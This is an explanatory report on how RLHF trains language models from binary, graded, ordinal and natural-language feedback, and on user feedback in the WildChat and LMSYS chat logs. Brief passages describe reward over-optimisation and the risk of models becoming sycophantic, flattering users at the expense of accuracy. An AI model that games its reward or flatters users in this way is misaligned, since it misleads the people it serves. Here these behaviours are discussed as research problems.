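# Graded and Natural-Language Feedback Compared with Binary Labels in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

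## How preference labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards outputs that people judge to be better. A newly trained language model can only continue text like the web pages it has seen, which is a different skill from following instructions. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a broad range of tasks and called the result InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

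The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports that most large-scale pipelines for training on human feedback still rely mainly on binary labels, which are judgements with only two possible values, such as "answer A is better than answer B". People who use chatbots also thank them, complain and correct them in their own words, which might provide a finer training signal. Whether developers can extract that signal, and whether training on it produces better models than training on binary labels, depends partly on how the two standard training methods, PPO and DPO, use a binary label.

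### From a label to a reward

Suppose a user asks a language model how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Developers have already trained the model on example answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They now have the model generate two answers. Answer A is "Six minutes, then into cold water." Answer B gives the same time after four paragraphs about egg proteins. A paid labeler reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make a preference pair.

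About 40 contractors labeled answers for InstructGPT. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers at once, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The labels were noisy, with contractors agreeing with one another about 73% of the time.

A label covers only the two answers in front of the labeler. To score answers that nobody has compared, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, a real number, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

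P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Developers then train a reward model to estimate r. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For a pair in which the labeler preferred A, the training loss is

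loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer, A, one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If it scores B one point above A, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

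Binary labels produce a graded reward. If 100 labelers compare the two egg answers and 73 pick A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1. If 95 pick A, the best gap is about 2.9. Real pairs seldom get so many labels, but the reward model generalises from thousands of similar pairs, and its output still varies smoothly.

The gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If every labeler slightly prefers short answers, the gap is as wide as if every labeler hated long ones. The classic justification for representing preferences with a single number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which requires preferences to be complete and consistent. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, where preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing.

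### PPO: training on the number

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a general reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In RLHF, PPO trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a new answer to the egg question, the reward model scores it without any person reading it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable.

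The size of each change depends on the advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected. A further network, the value function, supplies the expectation. Say it expects a reward of 1.2. An answer that scores 2.0 has an advantage of +0.8, one that scores 1.3 has +0.1, and one that scores 0.7 has −0.5. The push towards the first answer is eight times as strong as the push towards the second. A reward that could only be "good" or "bad" would treat the two alike. (In practice the algorithm computes advantages for each token, the word fragments in which a model writes, and the arithmetic is messier.)

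PPO also tracks a ratio: the probability of the answer under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The ratio starts at 1. Multiplying it by the advantage gives a quantity to maximise, but Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same data often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy was to clip the ratio:

objective = min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

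With ε at 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good answer has become 20% more probable, or a bad answer 20% less probable, moving it further in that direction does not increase the objective. If an update has instead made a bad answer 50% more probable, the "min" selects the unclipped term, which is the smaller of the two, so training can still correct the error. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, the version without clipping averaged −0.39 and the version with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82.

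Language model developers also restrain the policy by subtracting a penalty that grows as it moves away from the fine-tuned model it started from. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Ouyang and colleagues used this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which further training against an imperfect reward raises the reward but lowers true quality. Newer algorithms such as GRPO need less memory than PPO because they estimate the advantage without a value network. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists GRPO among PPO's successors.

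### DPO and KTO: training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal as before, high reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy, and used the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Read backwards, the same formula gives the reward in terms of the policy. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy:

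r(answer) = β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + β log Z

Z is the rescaling factor. It is very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log[π(B) / π₀(B)])

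The "reward" of an answer is now how much more probable it has become since training began. Each step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. The step is larger when B's reward is still higher than A's, and it shrinks towards zero as A's reward rises further above B's. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The weighting comes entirely from the state of the policy. The labeler supplies only the order of the pair, so the loss is the same whether they find answer B a little wordy or useless. PPO's reward model starts from the same order, but it fits a real-valued score to many pairs, and PPO then applies that score to fresh answers. DPO trains only on the fixed pairs it was given. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe DPO as simpler and say it takes less compute, though PPO did slightly better on average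 in their tests. Comparisons between a "continuous" reward and "binary" PPO need careful reading, because PPO already trains on a continuous number and the comparison can change only where that number comes from.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also does not need paired responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses marked good or bad. The method raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, relative to a reference point that reflects how far the policy as a whole has moved from its start. In the paper's experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO performed as well as or better than DPO.

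The same researchers also tested a truly binary reward by running a simplified PPO on fixed data, with +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. This method did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. A coarse reward can therefore work well, at least when the loss function suits it.

### The kinds of feedback a person can give

Choosing between two answers is only one way to judge them. The examples below show what feedback a person might give on answer B, the long one about egg proteins, and how developers can use it.

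| Kind of feedback | Example for answer B | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | "A is better than B" | A preference pair for a reward model or DPO |
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | A single bad example for KTO |
| Rating | 2 out of 5 | A target score, or pairs made from higher and lower ratings |
| Strength of preference | "A is much better than B" | A preference pair, often with the strength dropped |
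| Correction | The person deletes all but the last sentence | A model answer to imitate, or a pair with the original |
| Free text | "Right time, but far too long" | Guidance for writing an improved answer, or for scoring this one |
| Follow-up | "ok but how many minutes??" | A score that software infers from the message |

Developers have often collected finer-grained feedback and then discarded the detail. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes early work at Anthropic in which labelers marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a binary signal for the reward model. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, developers paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, so a pair rated 5 and 4 looks the same as a pair rated 5 and 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest keeping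 some of the detail in KTO by treating ratings above a threshold as good and those below it as bad, and giving extreme ratings more weight. They left losses built directly on scores to future work.

Researchers collect binary labels partly out of habit, but also because people use rating scales inconsistently, as *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes. One person's 3 may be another's 4. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids that problem, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer the answer they chose.

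The follow-up, the user's next message after a response, is the only entry in the table that nobody requested as feedback. The user writes it while trying to do something else, such as cook an egg. It may contain thanks, a complaint, a correction or just the next question. Because it concerns a single answer, DPO cannot use it until someone supplies a second answer for comparison. To get a number from it, researchers use software, commonly another language model, to infer a satisfaction score from the message.

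One advantage of a follow-up is that it comes from the person who had the problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers had not written most of the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. However, Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the PPO researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. If the same person does both, the model may become sycophantic, learning to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

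### Two senses of "continuous"

"Continuous" feedback can mean feedback with many grades, such as a score anywhere between 0 and 1, or feedback that keeps arriving while people use the model. Feedback can have either property without the other, as with a batch of 1-to-5 ratings bought once or a binary thumbs button in a live chatbot. When Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons and retraining "can be iterated continuously", they meant a repeating cycle in which every label was binary.

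Satisfaction scores inferred from follow-ups are both graded and collected continuously. If a model trained on them improves, the cause may be the finer grades, the fresher data, or both. Fresh data can include answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, and Lambert reports that preference data works better with such answers than with answers from a pool of other models. To isolate the value of finer grades, an experiment has to keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only the labels.

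The case for training on users' words depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether software can grade free text reliably, since a user who types "fine" may be satisfied or may have given up. The second is whether the finer signal trains better models than binary labels do, when the models are judged by something other than that signal. The third is what goes wrong when developers fit the reward to one person, who may be just as pleased by flattery as by a correct answer.

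## What theory says graded and worded feedback can add

A satisfaction score reveals more about what a user wants than a binary label only if it is accurate enough to make use of its wider range of values. A short calculation gives the accuracy at which the two are equally informative.

### The break-even noise level

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, and developers want to measure the reward gap between answers A and B, the short and long replies about boiling an egg. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. It adds up over independent observations, and the reciprocal of the total is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. One binary label carries

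information = s(1 − s), where s = σ(gap)

Here s is the chance that a person picks A. Suppose the person instead reports the gap as a number, which equals the true gap plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation d. This graded report gives information of 1/d², so it gives more information than a binary label whenever 1/d² exceeds s(1 − s).

| True gap | Chance of picking A | Information in one binary label | A graded reading wins if d is below |
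|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 4.7 |

These limits are generous, since 2 points is the difference between an even split and an 88% majority. A reading with d at 1 is worth four binary labels at gap 0 and 22 at gap 3. With d at 3, it is worth less than half a label at gap 0 and about two and a half at gap 3. At wide gaps, binary labels get the order right but reveal little about the size of the gap, because nearly everyone picks A whether the gap is 3 or 5.

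Each follow-up concerns only one answer, so measuring the gap between two answers takes two follow-ups. Subtracting one score from the other adds their variances, which lowers the limits to about 1.4 at a gap of 0 and 3.3 at a gap of 3.

The calculation also assumes that errors average out to zero. Suppose the software that scores follow-ups gives credit for polite wording, and the courteous answer B gets politer replies, which raise its score by half a point. If A is really better by 0.3, the measured gap approaches −0.2 as readings accumulate, because more data reduces random error but not systematic bias. After 10,000 readings with d at 1, the standard error is only 0.01, but B still ranks first. The same number of unbiased binary labels would have twice the standard error but would rank A first.

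### How noisy people's scores are

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scores can be a worse choice than comparisons, even though any two scores can be turned into a comparison. The researchers ran seven tasks with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned each person either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

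Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from numerical estimates in all seven tasks, and took less time. People apparently do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. When they judged distances between American cities, the comparisons derived from their estimates were wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for direct comparisons. The error rates were 18% and 6% for the areas of circles, and 17% and 13% for people's ages.

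A score still holds more detail than a comparison, so the researchers also estimated the true quantities by combining answers from five workers at a time. Comparisons gave better estimates of distance, with a squared error of 0.168 against 0.330 for scores. Scores were slightly better for counting spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in a small sample of each format, using questions with known answers, before choosing one. A later analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), found that the choice depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, but not on the number of items or judgements.

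### Reading strength from frequencies

The split among repeated labels on one pair shows how strong the preference is, as with the 73–27 vote on the egg answers. With 100 labels, the standard error on that gap of 1 is about 0.23.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that comparisons reveal the sizes of rewards if they are noisy, meaning that people judge inconsistently, but only the order of rewards if they are noiseless. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a simple example. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning an unknown amount. A perfectly consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 1 or 1,000. The risky action is the better choice only if the prize exceeds 10, and the judge's rankings don't reveal whether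 it does.

According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if people's choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the full set of choice probabilities determines every total reward up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Binary labels are then enough in principle, but few pairs get enough labels to estimate those probabilities. Large reward gaps are also hard to tell apart. The worse answer wins about one time in 150 when the gap is 5 and one time in 1,100 when it is 7, so a hundred labels would usually split 100–0 or 99–1 in both cases.

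A split vote is ambiguous too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × true gap

Labelers who don't read carefully may fall back on habits, such as preferring familiar formats. Suppose two answers explain how to soft-boil an egg, and answer B gives the wrong boiling time in its third paragraph. Labelers who skim it might split evenly between the answers, and a Bradley-Terry model would then give both the same score. Extra labels would not correct this, because a small difference in quality judged carefully produces the same data as a large difference judged carelessly. The information in each label also falls with the square of attention, so labelers who are a tenth as attentive must supply about a hundred times as many labels. A user who follows the recipe and gets a hard yolk has evidence the labelers lacked,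 which is a reason to use follow-ups from users whether or not feedback is graded.

### When raters differ

How often people choose one response over another measures the strength of their preference only if the variation in their choices is noise around a shared judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the label. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students.

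Suppose 80% of users are well off and each gain 1 unit from an answer that leaves the grants out, while the other 20% each gain 10 units from an answer that includes them. Including the grants gives an average benefit of 2 units per user, and leaving them out gives 0.8. But 80% of the labels favour leaving them out, so the Bradley-Terry model wrongly scores that answer 1.4 higher. The labels would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 units instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot identify which answer has the highest average benefit.

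The model does recover the ranking given by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, assuming unlimited data and a reward that can take any value. When the training loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the rewards rank the answers by Borda count.

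That order can contradict the majority. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A beats both alternatives, but its average win rate is 60% while B's is 64%, and the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. Adding a near-copy of C raises B's average to 72% and leaves A's at 60%. The ranking thus depends partly on which answers the developers sampled. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem especially likely with language models, which produce many paraphrases of one answer.

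Hidden context also arises when labelers apply different criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers instead predicted a range of rewards for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range.

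If disagreement acts like the same random noise on every answer, Bradley-Terry still ranks answers by their average benefit. If it doesn't, graded scores offer a remedy, because fitting a model to them by least squares recovers the average directly. A coarse grade may be enough. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models asking people only whether their preference is strong or weak, and cites earlier work in which a few bits of information about preference strength improved election outcomes. In the Pell Grant example, this question would separate the 20% with a great deal to gain from the 80% with little to lose.

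### Whether two scores of 0.8 mean the same thing

Averaging scores across people makes sense only if they use the scale the same way. A satisfaction score of 0.8 may come from a user who thanks the chatbot for everything or from one who is praising the best answer they have ever had. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a lenient reviewer who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who always scores between 0 and 0.4. A model trained on their raw scores would mostly learn which reviewer saw which item.

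Wang and Shah proved that people's scores can contain usable information beyond each person's ranking, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two items 0.9 and the worse 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer scores one item, and a coin toss decides which. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse item scores 0.1. If the strict reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.3 and the worse item scores 0.7. The gap is wider when the better item has the higher score (0.8, compared with 0.4), and the same holds for any two reviewers who each rank the items correctly.

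A rule therefore beats a coin toss if it picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. One such rule from the paper succeeds 54% of the time in this example. This small gain depends on assigning items at random, but chatbot users choose their own questions, and cheerful users may ask easier ones.

Even perfectly consistent scores are hard to compare between people. If someone always picks the answer with the higher reward for them, doubling all their rewards changes none of their choices, so the choices cannot show how much they care compared with anyone else. Developers can rescale each user's scores to have the same spread, but that assumes everyone cares equally. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 against comparing utilities between people. Later economists got more positive results by assuming that such comparisons are possible, but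 *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) says it has remained an open question when that assumption is justified.

### A guarantee for ordinal labels

Many annotation schemes let people mark a preference as "slightly better" or "about the same", which makes the label ordinal. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each such label as a number Z between 0 and 1, and replace the usual reward-model loss with

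loss = −Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

A Z of 1 gives the ordinary binary loss. A Z of 0.5 marks a tie and draws the two rewards together.

Their guarantee requires marginal unbiasedness, meaning that for every pair, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers A. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight varied widely but averaged within a pound of the truth. Under this condition, binary and ordinal labels have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they lead to the same reward model. With limited data, ordinal labels have the advantage of lower variance. If 75% of people prefer A, a binary label has a variance of 0.19. A three-level label that is 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half has the same average but a variance of 0.06.

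Liu and colleagues prove that ordinal labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

The condition is the weak point because it defines a label by how many people agree, while annotators naturally read "slightly better" as describing how much better the answer is. If everyone finds the short egg answer slightly better, the unbiased label is 1, because the whole population prefers it, but annotators who tick "slightly better" will produce an average of 0.75. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, which requires them to predict other people's opinions. In their experiments, they generated the labels from an existing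 reward model, so the condition held by construction.

The probability assigned to each grade is also somewhat arbitrary. The plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as its example for "slightly better", which implies a reward gap of 0.4, whereas 75% would imply 1.1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that learns from the data how wide the gap has to be before people move from one grade to the next. This method treats grades as measures of how strong a preference is, which is closer to what annotators mean by them.

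### The case that rankings are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the stronger claim that no algorithm that sees only binary comparisons can always find the model its developer would like best. Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the safer answer to a question about medicine, and model 2 gives the tidier answer to the egg question. A developer who cares more about medicine prefers model 1, while one who cares more about tidiness prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical labels. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

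The proof is valid, but it assumes the labels are noiseless. If the developers' choices were noisy in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, the first developer's labels on the medical pair would be more lopsided than the second's, and the data would differ. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequencies reflect agreement, not importance, since nearly everyone will reject an obvious spelling mistake as well as dangerous medical advice. This is a good objection to relying on Bradley-Terry, but it is an argument about how people behave, not an impossibility proof.

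The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A single binary question would distinguish the two developers, such as whether they would rather have model 1 or model 2, or whether they would rather fix the medical answer or tidy the egg answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem even derives numerical utilities from choices between gambles alone. The proof shows that developers have been asking too narrow a set of questions, and a graded scale is one of several ways to widen it.

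Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, then training the reward model to match those amounts. With enough data, this method finds the best model. The theorem assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1, which is reasonable for small amounts. It also assumes that people state what they would really pay, but the labelers in their study did not spend any money. The theorem covers only a single developer's preferences. With several labelers, the problem of comparing scales returns, and the paper handles it by dividing each labeler's values by their standard deviation.

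### What words can add

A remark such as "Right time, but far too long" contains more information than a rating because it identifies the fault. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*) sets out when such remarks speed up learning. In its framework, an agent takes an action and receives a written comment but never sees its reward. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of what might be true, such as "this user likes short answers without headings". After each comment, a checking procedure marks down every hypothesis that the comment contradicts.

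The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult it is to learn about rewards from comments. As an agent tries actions one after another, an action counts as new if two hypotheses can both fit all the comments so far but disagree about that action's reward by more than a set tolerance. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every action is new. A low value means a few comments settle most questions about reward.

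Xu and colleagues work out the measure for a puzzle in which the agent must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, each with n options.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | n^L |
| The position of the first wrong step | n × L |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L |
| All the right steps | 1 |

They also prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as rewards would.

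The same pattern appears in a simpler example closer to chatbots. Suppose a user has ten hidden yes-or-no style preferences, such as whether to use headings, jokes or metric units, and is satisfied only when an answer gets all ten right. If the user answers only "pass" or "fail", a model that tries the 1,024 combinations in random order needs about 500 attempts on average.

Comparisons do far better. The model can write two answers that differ only in whether they have headings, have a rater choose the better one, and then test jokes the same way. Ten comparisons settle all ten preferences. No method based on binary labels can guarantee fewer, since each label at best halves the number of possible combinations. With a score that counted the correct preferences, the model would also need about ten attempts if it changed one thing at a time, and fewer if it used better-designed tests. If a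 written comment named every error, the model would need only one correction.

These figures assume a perfectly consistent user. If the user picked the better answer only 73% of the time, the model would need about 25 comparisons for each preference, or 250 in all, to have a 94% chance of getting all ten right. With worded feedback, a user who names one error at a time must make about five remarks, because a random first attempt gets five preferences wrong on average. If the user types only "no, not like that", which names no error, the model gets only pass-or-fail feedback.

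Xu and colleagues' guarantees depend on similar assumptions. The agent's hypotheses must include the true one, the agent must interpret comments correctly, and the comments must be unbiased, meaning that on average they fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. Someone who complains about length when the real problem is a wrong boiling time violates the last assumption, as does someone who says thanks out of politeness. The researchers tested an algorithm based on the theory on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it generally earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. The algorithm guides a language model's choices at run time without retraining it, so neither the theorems nor the game results show that worded feedback trains a better policy than PPO or DPO.

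### Choosing what to compare

The ten-comparison result depended on changing one preference at a time. Two random answers would differ in about five preferences, and the user's choice would reveal only which answer matched more of them. Part of the apparent weakness of binary labels may therefore come from badly chosen pairs. Developers commonly generate a few answers to each prompt and label whatever pairs result. Because labeling answers costs much more than generating them, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating a large pool and labeling only the most informative pairs. For DPO, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single Fisher-type information matrix. In their experiments, choosing pairs by this criterion reached the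 same quality with fewer labels than common alternatives.

The comparisons also have to connect the items well. Shah and colleagues considered two groups of items with many comparisons inside each group and only one between them. The bound on the error then grows with the cube of the number of items, whereas it grows with the square when the comparisons are well spread. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, found a related trade-off in the common practice of generating N answers and pairing the best with one of the others. A larger N widens the gap between the two answers, which makes each label more useful, but leaves few comparisons among middling answers. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful.

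None of these designs applies directly to follow-ups. A chatbot user normally sees one answer to a question they chose, and decides whether to comment on it. Developers can choose how to interpret the comment, but they only get what the user bothers to write.

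## How users express satisfaction in recorded conversations

Two large public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, show what users write when nobody has asked them for feedback. Users often correct the chatbot or repeat a request, but they seldom praise it, and many leave after a single answer.

### The two main collections

*WildChat* (2024) describes a dataset of a million conversations from people who agreed to anonymous recording of their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations contain more than 2.5 million turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. LMSYS-Chat-1M also holds a million conversations, with 25 different language models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that this second dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models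 and rank the answers.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena mainly want to test models, while WildChat users more often have a task to finish. The LMSYS conversations are shorter than WildChat's, with simpler instructions and more odd or ill-defined requests. In the LMSYS data that Liu and colleagues used, 54% of conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, whereas WildChat users talked to OpenAI's GPT models. Differences in feedback between the two collections may therefore come from the models as much as from the users. Both collections predate mid-2024, so the complaints in them concern much weaker models than people use now.

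### Five kinds of feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' follow-ups into four negative categories and one positive one. They counted only explicit cues, so they did not count a satisfied user who simply asked the next question. The examples below are invented replies to a chatbot's answer about boiling an egg.

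| Category | Example | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I mean, how long for a soft yolk?" | 37 |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No, I wanted soft-boiled, not hard-boiled" | 18 |
| Point out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Is that from cold water or boiling?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The counts come from one researcher's reading of the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. A second annotator repeated part of the work, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on whether there was any feedback, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

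To collect feedback in bulk, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and had it quote and classify every piece of feedback in a conversation. Only 334,319 of the million conversations went beyond one turn. The model extracted 173,859 samples from these, about 15 negative for each positive. The researchers suggest that users give more negative feedback because correcting a chatbot is more likely than thanking it to get them a better answer.

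On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral extracted 134 passages, of which 58 matched the annotator's, a precision of 43%. It found 58% of the passages the annotator had marked (its recall). If precision was the same across the whole collection, about 75,000 of the 173,859 samples are feedback by the annotator's standard. Many of the errors are debatable. One user said they were interested in how the model worked, got a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, but the annotator read it as a new question. Mixtral never labelled praise as a complaint or the reverse.

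The researchers also tried a version closer to a satisfaction score. They dropped the categories and told Mixtral to find any text that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate it from 1 to 5. None of the 693 passages it returned matched the human annotations, so the test couldn't measure the quality of the ratings. Mixtral often rated the user's original request, which came before any answer. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help either, because the model gave the top rating to over 96% of its extractions.

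### How common feedback is

Estimates of how many WildChat conversations contain user feedback vary widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn conversations and found them in 12.8%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' extractor found feedback in 48.5% of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 34 randomly sampled conversations. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, so at least 88% of the conversations contained some.

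Much of this spread probably comes from how each team distinguished feedback from an ordinary next request. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot was inadequate. Another reader might think the user liked the plot and wanted to add to it.

The 34 conversations are part of a set of 109 that Liu and colleagues annotated in full. The other 75 came from LMSYS, though they later dropped one because of a labelling error.

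| User's message | WildChat: messages with feedback | LMSYS: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 of 34 | 43 of 74 |
| Third | 24 of 30 | 26 of 32 |
| Fourth | 26 of 29 | 13 of 17 |
| Fifth or later | 85 of 86 | 24 of 25 |

Nearly all of this feedback was negative. The LMSYS rates are probably too high for the whole collection, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already selected for containing feedback. Long conversations also overrepresent problems, because someone who gets a good answer at once has little reason to write a fifth message.

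Two annotators independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of categories. People can therefore apply these definitions fairly consistently, although both annotators co-wrote the study.

### How accurately software detects it

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With this prompt, the model found 69% of the feedback cases in short extracts that always ended in feedback. On full conversations, its recall fell to 36%, with a precision of 61%. The prompt from the earlier study had higher precision on full conversations (76%) but lower recall (27%).

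With the new prompt, the model's overall accuracy in detecting whether a message contained feedback was 42%. About 67% of the messages contained feedback, so a program that labelled every message as feedback would have been more accurate. Praise was especially hard to identify. When the model had to sort messages into positive, negative and neither, only 26% of those it labelled positive were positive.

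Shi and colleagues got better agreement by giving GPT-4 a detailed list of nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Its kappa with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the experts' agreement with one another. A more capable model and clearer definitions evidently help, but dissatisfaction, the more common signal, was still harder to agree on.

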